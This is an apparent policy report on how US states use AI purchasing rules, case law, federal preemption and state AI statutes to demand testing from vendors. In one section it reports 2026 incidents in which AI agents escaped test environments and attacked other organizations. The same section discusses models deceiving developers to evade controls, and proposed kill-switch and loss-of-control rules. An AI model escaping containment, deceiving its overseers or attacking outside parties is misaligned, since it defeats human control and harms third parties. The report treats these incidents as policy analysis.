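Many vendors whose FactSheets lacked results had probably not tested their products, or had results that would not have helped sales, because a company with good results has a reason to include them in a document that customers will read. The vendors in the study had also volunteered to take part, and those that stayed away might disclose even less. Vendors may disclose more in a confidential bid than in a form that the coalition might publish, but the researchers scored public and restricted FactSheets together, so their figures do not show whether this happens.

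Some vendors told the researchers they saw the form as a way to get attention, and some buyers wanted little more from it. A finance specialist for a small city said, "I don't care about the programming," and wanted to know how the product would solve the problem. The coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete and leaves each government to judge the answers.

The Federation of American Scientists article that called purchasing the first line of defense recommends that states require fact sheets whenever they award or renew an AI contract. Many more vendors would then fill them in, but they could still write "high accuracy" in an open text box unless the state also required specific figures such as an error rate.

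### What cities could not find out

Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They found participants through professional contacts and referrals, and large cities were overrepresented. Some of these researchers later worked on the FactSheet study, and that study's team also volunteered with the coalition, so the two studies are not fully independent.

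They concluded that cities most often acquired AI without a formal competition, though they gave no percentage. Cities used much the same routes as state governments, and some also accepted donated products. One employee believed their city had never bought anything related to AI, but colleagues said it had. Products acquired without a formal competition often skip the stage at which a buyer would send a FactSheet or negotiate a testing clause.

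Even in formal purchases, officials did not always know what to ask. One city bought a chatbot service without discussing the risk of false answers with the vendor. Vendors often did not provide basic information unless asked.

When officials did ask, many vendors refused to share model weights and training datasets. Two officials could not find out whether training data included copyrighted material, and two could not find out whether the vendor would train its models on city data. Three could not get accuracy figures by demographic group.

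Vendors often justified these refusals as protecting intellectual property. That is a good reason to withhold model weights, which could let a competitor copy the product, but a much weaker reason to withhold an error rate, which does not reveal how a system works. Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed one vendor that worried public records laws would give competitors its answers, and another that would not disclose its methods because "that's our edge". An agency could address part of this concern by keeping technical details confidential and publishing only the test results.

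Officials found it easier to act on a vendor's refusal to share information when they had authority within their own government. One city's council had adopted a policy requiring an AI review before a purchase. When a vendor told the city's data chief that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary, she rejected the purchase. In other cities, reviewers could object to a purchase but not stop it, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards. Some states have the same weakness, since only slightly more than half of the state AI officers in NASCIO's survey could enforce their policies.

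There seems to be no similar interview study of state purchasing staff, but state contracts provide indirect evidence. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the percentages from California, Florida and Utah described earlier come from 3,771 provisions in 215 contracts. That is a smaller sample than the article's reference to thousands of contracts suggests. About 2.4 percent of the provisions, or roughly 90, concerned fairness and accountability, the category that includes bias testing. Even if each was in a different contract, about 125 of the 215 contracts had none. Some of those contracts may still set accuracy targets, which the researchers could have counted in another category.

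### What a contract is worth to a vendor

State and local governments spend well over $100 billion a year on technology, several times OpenAI's 2025 revenue of roughly $13 billion. Together they could be a powerful customer, but thousands of governments spend that money separately, and it also pays for laptops, networks and tax systems.

The median state AI contract is worth about $1 million. Even if a state paid all of it in one year, it would have been less than 0.01 percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. California State University's much larger contract, at $13 million a year, would have been 0.1 percent. If all 50 states had signed contracts of that size, their $650 million total would have been 5 percent. Losing that much would matter to OpenAI, but no single state can threaten it with that.

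Tyler Technologies had revenue of about $2.1 billion in 2024, so a $1 million contract would be about 0.05 percent of that. But Tyler sells software almost entirely to governments, so if many of them adopted the same testing requirement, it would have to comply or lose much of its business.

Small vendors have even more reason to comply with one buyer's requirements. Eight of the nine vendor employees in the FactSheet study worked at companies with 50 people or fewer. For a company with $4 million in annual revenue, a $1 million contract would equal a quarter of that revenue. The company might well run a new test to win the contract if the test cost much less than the contract was worth.

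A state has the most influence over companies that sell mainly to governments. It may still have some influence over OpenAI and Anthropic, which have offered 50 percent discounts to get their assistants into government offices. Both companies already test their models and publish some of the results. Giving a state the results for the exact version it is buying would take little extra work, so a state is much more likely to get existing results than a new test.

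### Who can answer a question about testing

The company that signs the contract often did not build the model. A developer may train it, a software company may build a product on it, and a reseller may sell that product to an agency, so each can answer different questions about testing.

The developer knows how it trained the model and how often the model makes false statements in the developer's own tests, but it usually does not know how a state benefits office will use the model. The software company can test its finished product, for example by giving it 500 questions about benefit rules and checking the answers, but it cannot describe training data it has never seen. A reseller may only be able to pass on documents from the other two.

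Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they could not answer some questions about models such as GPT-4. Because so many products use the same models, some vendors suggested adding standard answers about the common ones to the FactSheet. Software companies would then not each have to write their own vague account of OpenAI's training data. In June 2024, the coalition was already revising its vendor agreement to cover products that rely on another company's AI.

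A stricter federal proposal, a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, would make contractors responsible for compliance by their subcontractors and commercial AI vendors, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government*. The government could also run automated assessments of an AI system and suspend its use if the system did not comply. Such a clause gives a reseller a strong reason to demand information from the developer, but a small reseller has little power to get it and might stop offering the product instead.

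### Whether vendors changed their testing

There are a few documented cases of vendors and buyers acting on demands for information, but very few involve new tests:

| Case | What happened | New testing by the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| SymSoft and California's tax department | SymSoft had to test its assistant against a 95 percent accuracy target | Yes, for this product |
| GovAI FactSheets | Vendors completed 39 forms by October 2025 | None reported |
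| Drone vendor | It told a city about its system's limits, and the city decided not to use the drones where accuracy was low | None reported |
| Vendor that called its performance information proprietary | The city did not buy the product | None reported |
| Zoom | A city stopped paying because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker | None reported |
| Federal draft clause | Contractors warned that it could discourage them from using AI | None; this is a prediction |

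SymSoft is the clearest example of a vendor running tests because a state demanded them. It tested its own assistant, which it had adapted for California, and there is no sign that this changed how Anthropic tests Claude. The state paid SymSoft only $1 for the trial, so the company presumably took the work hoping to win the later contract.

The FactSheets show that vendors will publish documents when public buyers request them, but not that the requests led to tests, since a vendor could fill in the form with results it already had. One city privacy specialist told Kuehnert and colleagues that a vendor had been willing to give an imperfect answer because it did not see the question as a trap. The city and the vendor were then able to keep improving the system. This is the study's closest example of a product changing after a buyer asked about it, but it does not mention a new test.

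Neither interview study describes a vendor that withdrew a bid because of questions about testing. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), a contractors' group, warned that the federal clause could have a "chilling effect" on contractors' use of AI. So far, the recorded influence has been industry's on the government, which the group thanked for considering industry's comments and taking more time over the clause.

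In several cities, buyers did the testing themselves. One city had bought a system that detects gunshots, and the vendor neither shared performance evaluations nor explained how to assess the system. City staff developed their own measures and monitored the system. Some officials liked doing this because it let them choose what to measure and kept the vendor from reporting only its best results. Seven of the 19 interviewees thought vendors should do the testing, and many cities lack the staff for it. One official in a large city could get a performance figure from a vendor but did not know whether the figure was good.

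A city or state that tests a product on its own cases does not need the model developer to answer a questionnaire. But it does need access to the product before it commits to a purchase, and Johnson and colleagues found that cities usually had to sign a contract to get access. One way around this is a paid trial with a right to cancel, like the one California gave SymSoft.

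## What federal law lets a state demand as a buyer

A vendor that does not want to hand over test results can decline to bid. It could also sue, arguing that the state has no right to ask for them. That argument would be weaker against a purchasing rule than against a state law regulating AI companies, because federal courts give a state more freedom when it spends its own money.

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have inferred from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily, a rule known as the dormant Commerce Clause. The rule does not apply when a state buys or sells goods as a business would, because courts then treat it as a market participant. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, still applies, as does the rest of the Constitution. Five Supreme Court cases,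 none of them about software, show how much freedom a state has as a buyer.

### The five cases

In *Reeves v. Stake* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that South Dakota could serve its own residents first when selling cement from a state-owned plant. During a shortage in 1978, the state had cut off Reeves, a Wyoming concrete company that had bought about 95 percent of its cement there for twenty years. The Court reasoned that a state running a business can choose its trading partners as a private company can. Courts apply the same rule when a state is the buyer.

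*South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke* (1984) limited that freedom. Alaska sold timber from state land on condition that the buyer partly process the logs in Alaska before shipping them out. Four justices wrote that a state may set terms in a market it has joined, such as timber sales, but may not use them to control another market, such as timber processing. They noted that a private seller usually has no say over what happens to its goods after the sale. Only four justices joined this part, so it carries less weight than a majority ruling.

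In *Wisconsin v. Gould* (1986), the state refused to buy from any company that had broken federal labor law in three separate cases within five years, according to the opinion on FindLaw. The ban was automatic and lasted three years. Gould Inc. was banned because of orders against divisions it no longer owned, all of them outside Wisconsin. The state also refused to buy other companies' products if they contained Gould parts.

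Wisconsin argued that it was only deciding how to spend its money. The justices unanimously called this "a distinction without a difference, at least in this case." The state had conceded that it wanted to deter labor violations, and Congress had given that job to a federal board. The justices added that the market participant doctrine comes from the Commerce Clause and gives states no general permission to act where Congress has legislated. But the Court left room for some purchasing decisions that take labor conduct into account.

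The *Boston Harbor* case (1993) involved such a decision. The Massachusetts authority cleaning up the harbor required every contractor on the project to accept an agreement with construction unions, which included a ban on strikes. Non-union contractors sued under the same federal labor law, and the Court unanimously ruled against them. The authority wanted to finish one project on time, as a private developer might, and the condition ended with the project, whereas Wisconsin had punished conduct unrelated to its own contracts.

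In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Massachusetts law that barred state agencies, with some exceptions, from buying from companies that did business in Burma. Three months after the state enacted the law, Congress passed its own sanctions, which the president could tighten or relax. The Court ruled that the state law undercut the president's flexibility in foreign policy, even though the state and Congress both opposed Burma's military government.

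*Crosby* is relevant to the state bans on Chinese AI. A rule that keeps DeepSeek's chatbot off state devices protects the state's own records, an interest that was not at stake in Massachusetts's Burma law. A state that refused to buy from any American company with customers in China would be much closer to the law the Court struck down.

### Two clauses in an AI contract

Suppose a state is buying software that scores benefit claims. One clause requires the vendor to test the model used under the contract for bias. Another requires the vendor to certify that it has policies against harmful bias in all its products. No court appears to have ruled on AI purchasing terms like these, so the comparison below is inferred from older cases.

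The testing clause is easy to defend. The state runs the benefits program and has to answer for discrimination in it, so it has as good a reason to require the test as to require steel inspections before building a bridge. The duty covers one system and ends with the contract, like the Boston Harbor agreement. The vendor may sell the same model elsewhere and fix it for all its customers, but courts have generally accepted such side effects.

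The state could probably extend the clause to a model developer that has not signed the contract. In *White v. Massachusetts Council of Construction Employers* (1983), the Court let Boston require contractors on city-funded projects to hire residents for at least half the work, and it did not limit the city to companies it had dealt with directly. By the same reasoning, a state could ask the company selling the scoring software to get test results from the developer whose model runs inside it.

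The certification clause covers products the state is not buying and customers it has no dealings with. A vendor could cite *Wunnicke* to argue that the state has gone beyond the market it joined, and *Gould* to argue that the state is using its spending to correct companies' behavior. Officials' words could help the vendor. Wisconsin's admission about its purpose hurt its case in *Gould*, and Governor Newsom's March 2026 order describes procurement as a tool to "shape market behavior."

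The clause could also face a First Amendment challenge. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a federal rule that made groups receiving money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could choose what to fund, but it could not use the funding to make a group profess a belief outside the funded program. Requiring a company to certify that it rejects bias is open to a similar objection. Requiring a factual statement about what tests the company ran would be safer.

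States can fairly respond that a company's general practices are evidence of whether it is a reliable supplier, and that buyers routinely ask about a bidder's finances and safety record. The line between product and company is also less clear for AI than for timber, because an AI company often uses the same model for every customer.

The certification clause may also survive because there is little federal law for it to conflict with. In both *Gould* and *Crosby*, the state rule conflicted with a federal statute, and Congress has not passed a general law on AI companies. The Commerce Clause also does not bar every state rule that affects other states. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in conditions the state considered cruel, although nearly all of its pork comes from other states. California was acting as a regulator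 in that case, and states have more freedom when they act as buyers.

Careful drafting would remove most of the risk. If the state asked only for the policies that apply to the scoring software, and explained how they affect benefit claims, the clause would look like an ordinary purchasing term. Debarment raises the same issue. Texas's version depends on violations in the state's own contracts, so it is easier to defend than the N-5-26 proposal to exclude companies over court findings about their conduct elsewhere. That proposal resembles Wisconsin's list. A company on such a list could also claim violations of due process and equal protection. *Trustworthiness in Public Contracting* (Kaplan 2002) includes both among the grounds for challenging "political trustworthiness" requirements.

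### What the December 2025 order exempts

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set a policy of replacing state AI laws with a single, light national standard. Its exemption for state purchasing is narrower than many accounts suggested. Section 8 only bars the officials drafting a proposal for Congress from suggesting preemption of "otherwise lawful" state laws on a few subjects, including "State government procurement and use of AI" (Federal Register, 2025).

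The rest of the order contains no such exemption. Section 3 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the policy. Section 4 directed the Commerce Department to list the most onerous ones. Under section 5, states with laws on that list lose access to part of a federal broadband program, and agencies must consider whether to attach similar conditions to other grants.

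An executive order cannot by itself displace state law, as Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, pointed out when Trump signed this one, according to Government Technology. The task force has to win in court, and purchasing rules would make poor targets. One of its suggested grounds for suing is that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, and the market participant doctrine is most effective against that claim.

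The grant conditions are a greater risk to states because an agency could use them without first winning a case against the state. The order does not define "state AI law", so it is unclear whether a clause written by a purchasing office would count. A statute such as Texas's SB 1964 would more clearly count, though a federal agency would have to decide that it conflicted with the policy.

### The framework and the FRONTIER Act

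The White House published the resulting proposal to Congress, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in March. It keeps the exemption in different words and also recommends that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development." A state contract that specified how a developer must train its models could fall under both the exemption and the prohibition.

Congress has worked on several versions since. A House draft in June would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years but let states regulate AI use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On July 23, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a narrower bill with four colleagues, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER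 Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

The three texts protect purchasing to different degrees:

| Text | What it leaves to the states | Would it protect a company-wide certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | "State government procurement and use of AI" | Arguably, if the certification is "otherwise lawful" |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Requirements governing "a state's own use of AI" | Doubtful, since it covers what other customers use |
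| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Requirements governing "the procurement or use of AI systems by State governments" | Probably, since bidding rules govern procurement |

*The FRONTIER Act*, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle them, and reporting of safety incidents. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

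Bias in a benefits system falls well outside that definition, so the bill would not affect a bias test even without the purchasing exemption. The exemption matters more for the kind of request California could have made before its deal with OpenAI. Loss of control over a deployed model is a preempted subject, so a state could require an AI developer to report every instance only because the bill lets states set rules for their own purchases.

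Cities are in a weaker position than states. The bill's ban applies to states and their "political subdivisions", which include cities and counties, but the purchasing exemption mentions only buying by state governments. On a literal reading, San José might lose the power to demand a developer's catastrophic-risk test results in a contract while California kept it. The city could cite *Boston Harbor*, where the Court was reluctant to assume that Congress meant to restrict a government managing its own project. Adding "and local" to the exemption would make clear that it covers cities.

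None of this is law. In September 2026 the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19, with the full text to follow. The purchasing exemption could change in that text.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether they would exempt purchasing. Any bill that has not passed when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 will have to start again.

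The administration has acted against state laws that regulate companies, but there is no public sign of a federal lawsuit against a state's AI purchasing rules. In August 2026 the Justice Department backed a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). A July proposal aimed at ideology in state AI laws singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed, according to Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The Justice Department formed a second AI task force in November, but its job is to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

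### Federal purchasing terms

The federal government also uses its purchasing to influence AI, and its aims change with the administration. President Biden's 2023 order on AI led to White House guidance in 2024 on how agencies should use and buy the technology. Covington's *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (2025) described the guidance as part of a safety-focused approach. That approach, like many state rules, sought safeguards for privacy, civil rights and equity.

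In July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's rationale is that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but can decide what it buys, which is the same distinction that courts draw for states.

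The White House budget office issued instructions that December requiring vendors to supply an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document, guidance for users and a way to report answers that break the principles. These requests are modest, and a large developer already has most of the documents. The order is tougher on a vendor that fails to comply, since contracts must require the vendor to pay for removing its system if the agency ends the contract for that reason.

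GSA, the federal purchasing agency, went further in a draft AI clause it released for comment in March 2026. Under the draft, the government would own its data, and the vendor could not use that data to train models for other customers. California's standard terms contain a similar limit, so a vendor could comply with both. But GSA also wanted the right to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose, which would leave a vendor little room to enforce its own limits on use.

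### The Anthropic designation

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

An agency that dislikes a vendor's terms can choose another vendor, but the designation went further. It also limits other contractors' use of the company's products, so it affects deals in which the government is not the buyer. A state that tried something similar could face a dormant Commerce Clause challenge under *Wunnicke*. That clause restrains only states, but the federal government must still follow its purchasing statutes and the First Amendment.

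Courts have reached different results on two designations made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other, 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

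The August ruling is directly relevant to states because the First Amendment binds them too. In two 1996 cases, the Supreme Court held that local governments could not punish contractors for their speech or political loyalties by cutting off their business. A state could drop an AI company because its model failed a test, but it would have a much weaker legal case for dropping the company because its chief executive had criticized the governor, despite the state's freedom as a market participant.

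California's contract terms on monitoring accuracy and bias work only if the vendor keeps some control over the model. But in its September ruling, the appeals court accepted that such control can make a supplier a risk to the Pentagon, and California's own review of federal designations could not change that.

### When federal and state terms conflict

A vendor with both federal and state contracts has to satisfy both buyers. The federal contract does not by itself excuse the vendor from its promises to the state, so the vendor first has to find out whether the terms conflict.

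State and federal purchasing requirements often don't conflict. A state may ask for a benefits model's error rates by race, and a federal agency may ask for a politically neutral model. Measuring error rates does not make a model partisan, so the vendor can satisfy both buyers. A conflict becomes possible if the state also requires the vendor to adjust the model's scores until every group has the same approval rate, because a federal official might regard the adjustment as ideological.

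The vendor can then sell separate editions. It might adjust the state's version through settings, instructions or an output filter and leave the federal version unchanged. This is fairly cheap when the difference lies outside the model. It costs much more when the terms concern training, because the company would have to train the model further for one customer and test it again.

Separate editions do not help with a company-wide certification, because it covers everything the vendor sells. Suppose a state required AI companies to certify that they prevent unlawful surveillance by any customer, while a federal contract allowed every lawful use. A vendor could keep both promises as long as it and the federal agency agreed on what was lawful. If they disagreed about a particular program, the vendor might have to break its federal contract to keep its certificate true.

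Federal money can also affect a state's AI contracts. California's health department uses Claude for internal work on Medicaid, which the federal government partly funds. If the federal government lawfully attached a condition on AI to that money, the department would have to comply or risk losing funds, and its vendor contract would need to change.

A vendor that cannot reconcile two buyers' terms can ask one of them for an exception or give up one customer. Most companies would probably give up a single state before the federal government, because the federal government buys far more. Anthropic is a partial counterexample, since it kept its restrictions, lost federal work, and still won a statewide agreement in California that June. But it was defending limits it had chosen itself, and a company has much less reason to give up federal work over a state's contract clause.

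## State AI laws compared with purchasing rules

A vendor that gives up a state's contracts must still obey the state's laws if it does business there. Several states have passed laws that share some aims with purchasing rules. California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Colorado regulates software that influences important decisions about people. California's law has applied since January 1, 2026, and the other three states' laws take effect at the start of 2027.

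### Laws on frontier developers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a general-purpose model. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The framework must also cover how the company protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using them internally. The bill sets the same threshold for a catastrophe as the federal FRONTIER Act.

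When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger.

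SB 53 does not require any particular test, and each company sets its own danger thresholds. But a large developer that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about it, can owe up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty. The framework is a stronger version of the vendor attestations California has considered, because it is public and covers the whole company. The law also protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report dangers to the attorney general, so the state may learn things that a company would leave out of a bid.

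An earlier version of California's law would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators dropped them to address opposition, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A state contract has no such exception unless the parties write one in, so a purchasing clause could be stricter for a developer than the statute on this point.

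New York Governor Kathy Hochul approved the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

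New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Large developers must register with the office, name their owners, and share its operating costs, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. BillTrack50 (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Davis Polk noted that the state attorney general can also enforce some of the duties.

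Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside checks. Its law, SB 315, requires major frontier developers to have independent audits every year (Fox-Sowell, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026), starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed and replaced it before it took effect. The original law would have required companies to use reasonable care with high-risk systems and to assess their impact every year. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), concern about overregulation and the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws led to a bipartisan committee that recommended the changes.

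The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers software that materially influences decisions in seven areas: education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits. It has no exemption for small companies. Vendors must tell their customers what the software is for, what kinds of data it was trained on, and when they should not use it. They must also notify customers of updates likely to affect the software's results.

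The customer, such as an employer or lender, must tell people that it uses the software. If the decision goes against someone, the customer has 30 days to explain the software's role. The person can then have wrong data corrected and, where "commercially reasonable", ask for a human review. The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence and may not simply accept the software's output.

The law does not require error rates, bias tests or audits. It also excludes fraud prevention, so it probably doesn't cover software like California's unemployment fraud score.

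Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Companies normally get 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, but the attorney general can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations.

Colorado's narrower replacement for its AI Act is set to take effect on January 1, 2027. When the governor signed the law in May, a pending lawsuit by xAI could still have delayed it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the January 1 date on November 20.

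### The comparison

| | Frontier laws (California, New York, Illinois) | Colorado's decision law | Purchasing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Mainly large developers of the most capable models | Vendors and users of decision software, whatever their size | Companies that choose to sell to the state |
| Speed of adoption | Nearly nine months from bill to signature for SB 53 | 13 days for the replacement, after two years of attempts to revise the first law | One day to sign an order, then months or years to write the rules |
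| Evidence required | The developer's own risk assessments and incident reports | Descriptions of uses, training data and known limits | Varies: security tests, accuracy monitoring, impact assessments or signed statements |
| Outside checking | Yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 | None | Common for security, rare for accuracy or bias |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Up to $20,000 per violation | Lost contract, sometimes debarment |
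| Public visibility | Frameworks and release reports are public; California's incident reports are not | Notices go to the people affected, documentation to customers | Rules are usually public; completed assessments usually are not |
| Undoing by a new governor | Needs the legislature | Needs the legislature | Easy for orders and manuals; needs the legislature for statutes such as Texas's SB 1964 |

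A governor can still weaken a statute by neglecting its enforcement. New York's governor appoints the head of the department that runs the RAISE Act. A new governor would have less control over enforcement in California and Colorado, where voters elect the attorneys general who enforce those states' AI laws.

### A small vendor and a large developer

Suppose a company with $4 million in yearly revenue uses a frontier developer's language model in software that scores people's eligibility for benefits. The frontier laws don't apply to the company because it did not train the model. The model's developer is covered, but its published risk assessments would address weapons and cyberattacks and would not help a benefits agency find out how often the software rejects eligible people.

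The states' purchasing terms require more relevant evidence. In Texas, if the software counts as a heightened scrutiny system, the agency must review its performance before using it, and the agency or the vendor must write an impact assessment. In California, the contract would require the vendor to track accuracy and bias. North Carolina would require security tests if the product handled tax or health records. The vendor could lose its contract in any of these states, a serious loss for a company of this size.

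Colorado's law would also apply to the vendor, but perhaps not to its customer, because a "deployer" under the law is a person "doing business in Colorado" and a state benefits agency may not fit that description. If it doesn't, the vendor might not have to give the agency any documentation, and applicants might not get the notice or the human review. The agency could avoid the problem by putting the same duties in the contract.

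If the vendor also sold a version that scored tenants for landlords, the purchasing terms would not cover those sales. Colorado's law would.

Suppose a frontier developer with $2 billion in revenue sells an assistant to banks and consumers but has no government customers. It must publish a framework and report serious incidents in California, register in New York and, from 2028, undergo yearly audits in Illinois. No state purchasing rule applies to it, and it would lose no sales if it were debarred.

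Even when a developer sells to a state, the contract terms usually cover only the product the state buys. The developer's most dangerous model may be one it is still testing and has not sold. SB 53 covers that model by requiring summaries of risks from internal use.

### California after the 2026 security incidents

*Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* (Kuang, 2026) reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and attacked other organizations in several incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in in July. Newsom responded with two statutes and an executive order.

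SB 813, signed on September 9, sets up a system for approving independent organizations that assess AI models for safety. AB 1405, signed the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. Neither law seems to require frontier developers to hire these assessors or auditors.

Nine days later Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which the California Governor's Office published. It set deadlines for carrying out both laws, May 1, 2027 for the rules on verification organizations and December 1, 2027 for the auditors. It also asked the Government Operations Agency whether the state could require four further things:

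- verifiers based inside large developers' labs
- independent checks of the safety documents that developers already have to file
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, tested regularly
- reports on a wider range of incidents in which developers lose control of a model

The last item addressed a gap in SB 53, which counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in apparently injured nobody, and OpenAI could argue that the deception provision did not apply either. A state with a law on AI safety incidents could therefore have no clear right to a report on an incident this alarming.

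The agency's recommendations, released on November 18, went beyond the order's four questions, judging by the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under them, the state would set minimum safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and use. It could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. It could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

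The legislature would have to turn these proposals into law. Newsom suggested in September that he might call a special session on AI, but he leaves office in January 2027. His successor could ignore the November report. The duties to approve verifiers and register auditors are in statute, so the next governor would have to carry them out, though perhaps more slowly than N-9-26 directs.

### Why California used statutes

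In order N-5-26, issued in March 2026, Newsom called purchasing one of government's most powerful tools, and by November his administration was proposing shutdown powers. This was less of a reversal than it looks, because California was already using statutes for catastrophic risks. Newsom had signed SB 53 six months before the March order, which mostly concerned other problems, such as illegal images, bias and surveillance.

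The incidents showed why purchasing is a poor fit for those risks. A buyer can refuse a product or end a contract, but it can't order a company to turn off a model that other customers use. It would also struggle to put inspectors in a lab whose unreleased models it isn't buying, and a developer could refuse inspections and give up the contract. California's contracts are too small for their loss to cost OpenAI or Anthropic much. Court rulings on state purchasing also make it harder to defend contract terms that cover a company's conduct toward everyone else.

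Politics probably mattered as much as legal power. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Kuang attributes Newsom's later change of position to growing public alarm. Industry leaders had also backed a slowdown by then, which made a tougher law easier to support.

A strong statute could still help state buyers. If California required independent tests of frontier models, its purchasing staff could ask for the results without having to persuade each developer to run the tests.

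### Arguments for using purchasing

Supporters of purchasing rules often argue that they can be changed faster than laws. California dropped its AI disclosure form within a year and replaced it with a contract clause, without a legislative vote. Any state could widen the definition of a reportable incident in its next contract while legislators were still debating SB 53's wording.

Purchasing rules are faster to change than laws when an office changes a clause it already controls, but they lose much of that advantage when several departments have to agree on a new policy. Eight months after Executive Order N-5-26, California does not appear to have published any certifications. Colorado's replacement AI law took 13 days from introduction to signature, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), although legislators had spent two years trying to revise the original.

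Buying AI can also teach officials how it works. SB 53 uses this knowledge by having the California Department of Technology, which negotiates the state's AI contracts, recommend updates to the law's definitions each year. The Government Operations Agency, which wrote the November recommendations, includes both of the state's main purchasing departments, according to DLA Piper.

A department that has bought a call-center assistant knows something about wrong answers and staff who trust them too much, which would help it write a law like Colorado's, but it has learned little from that purchase about whether a model could help make a biological weapon. The state consulted four outside experts on the November report, including Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and regulation.

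The third argument is that a state can try a rule on its own vendors before imposing it on everyone. If Colorado's agencies had first required yearly impact assessments from their vendors, legislators would have had actual costs and completed assessments to study instead of competing predictions. Texas can now run such a trial because SB 1964 requires assessments for the most consequential government systems.

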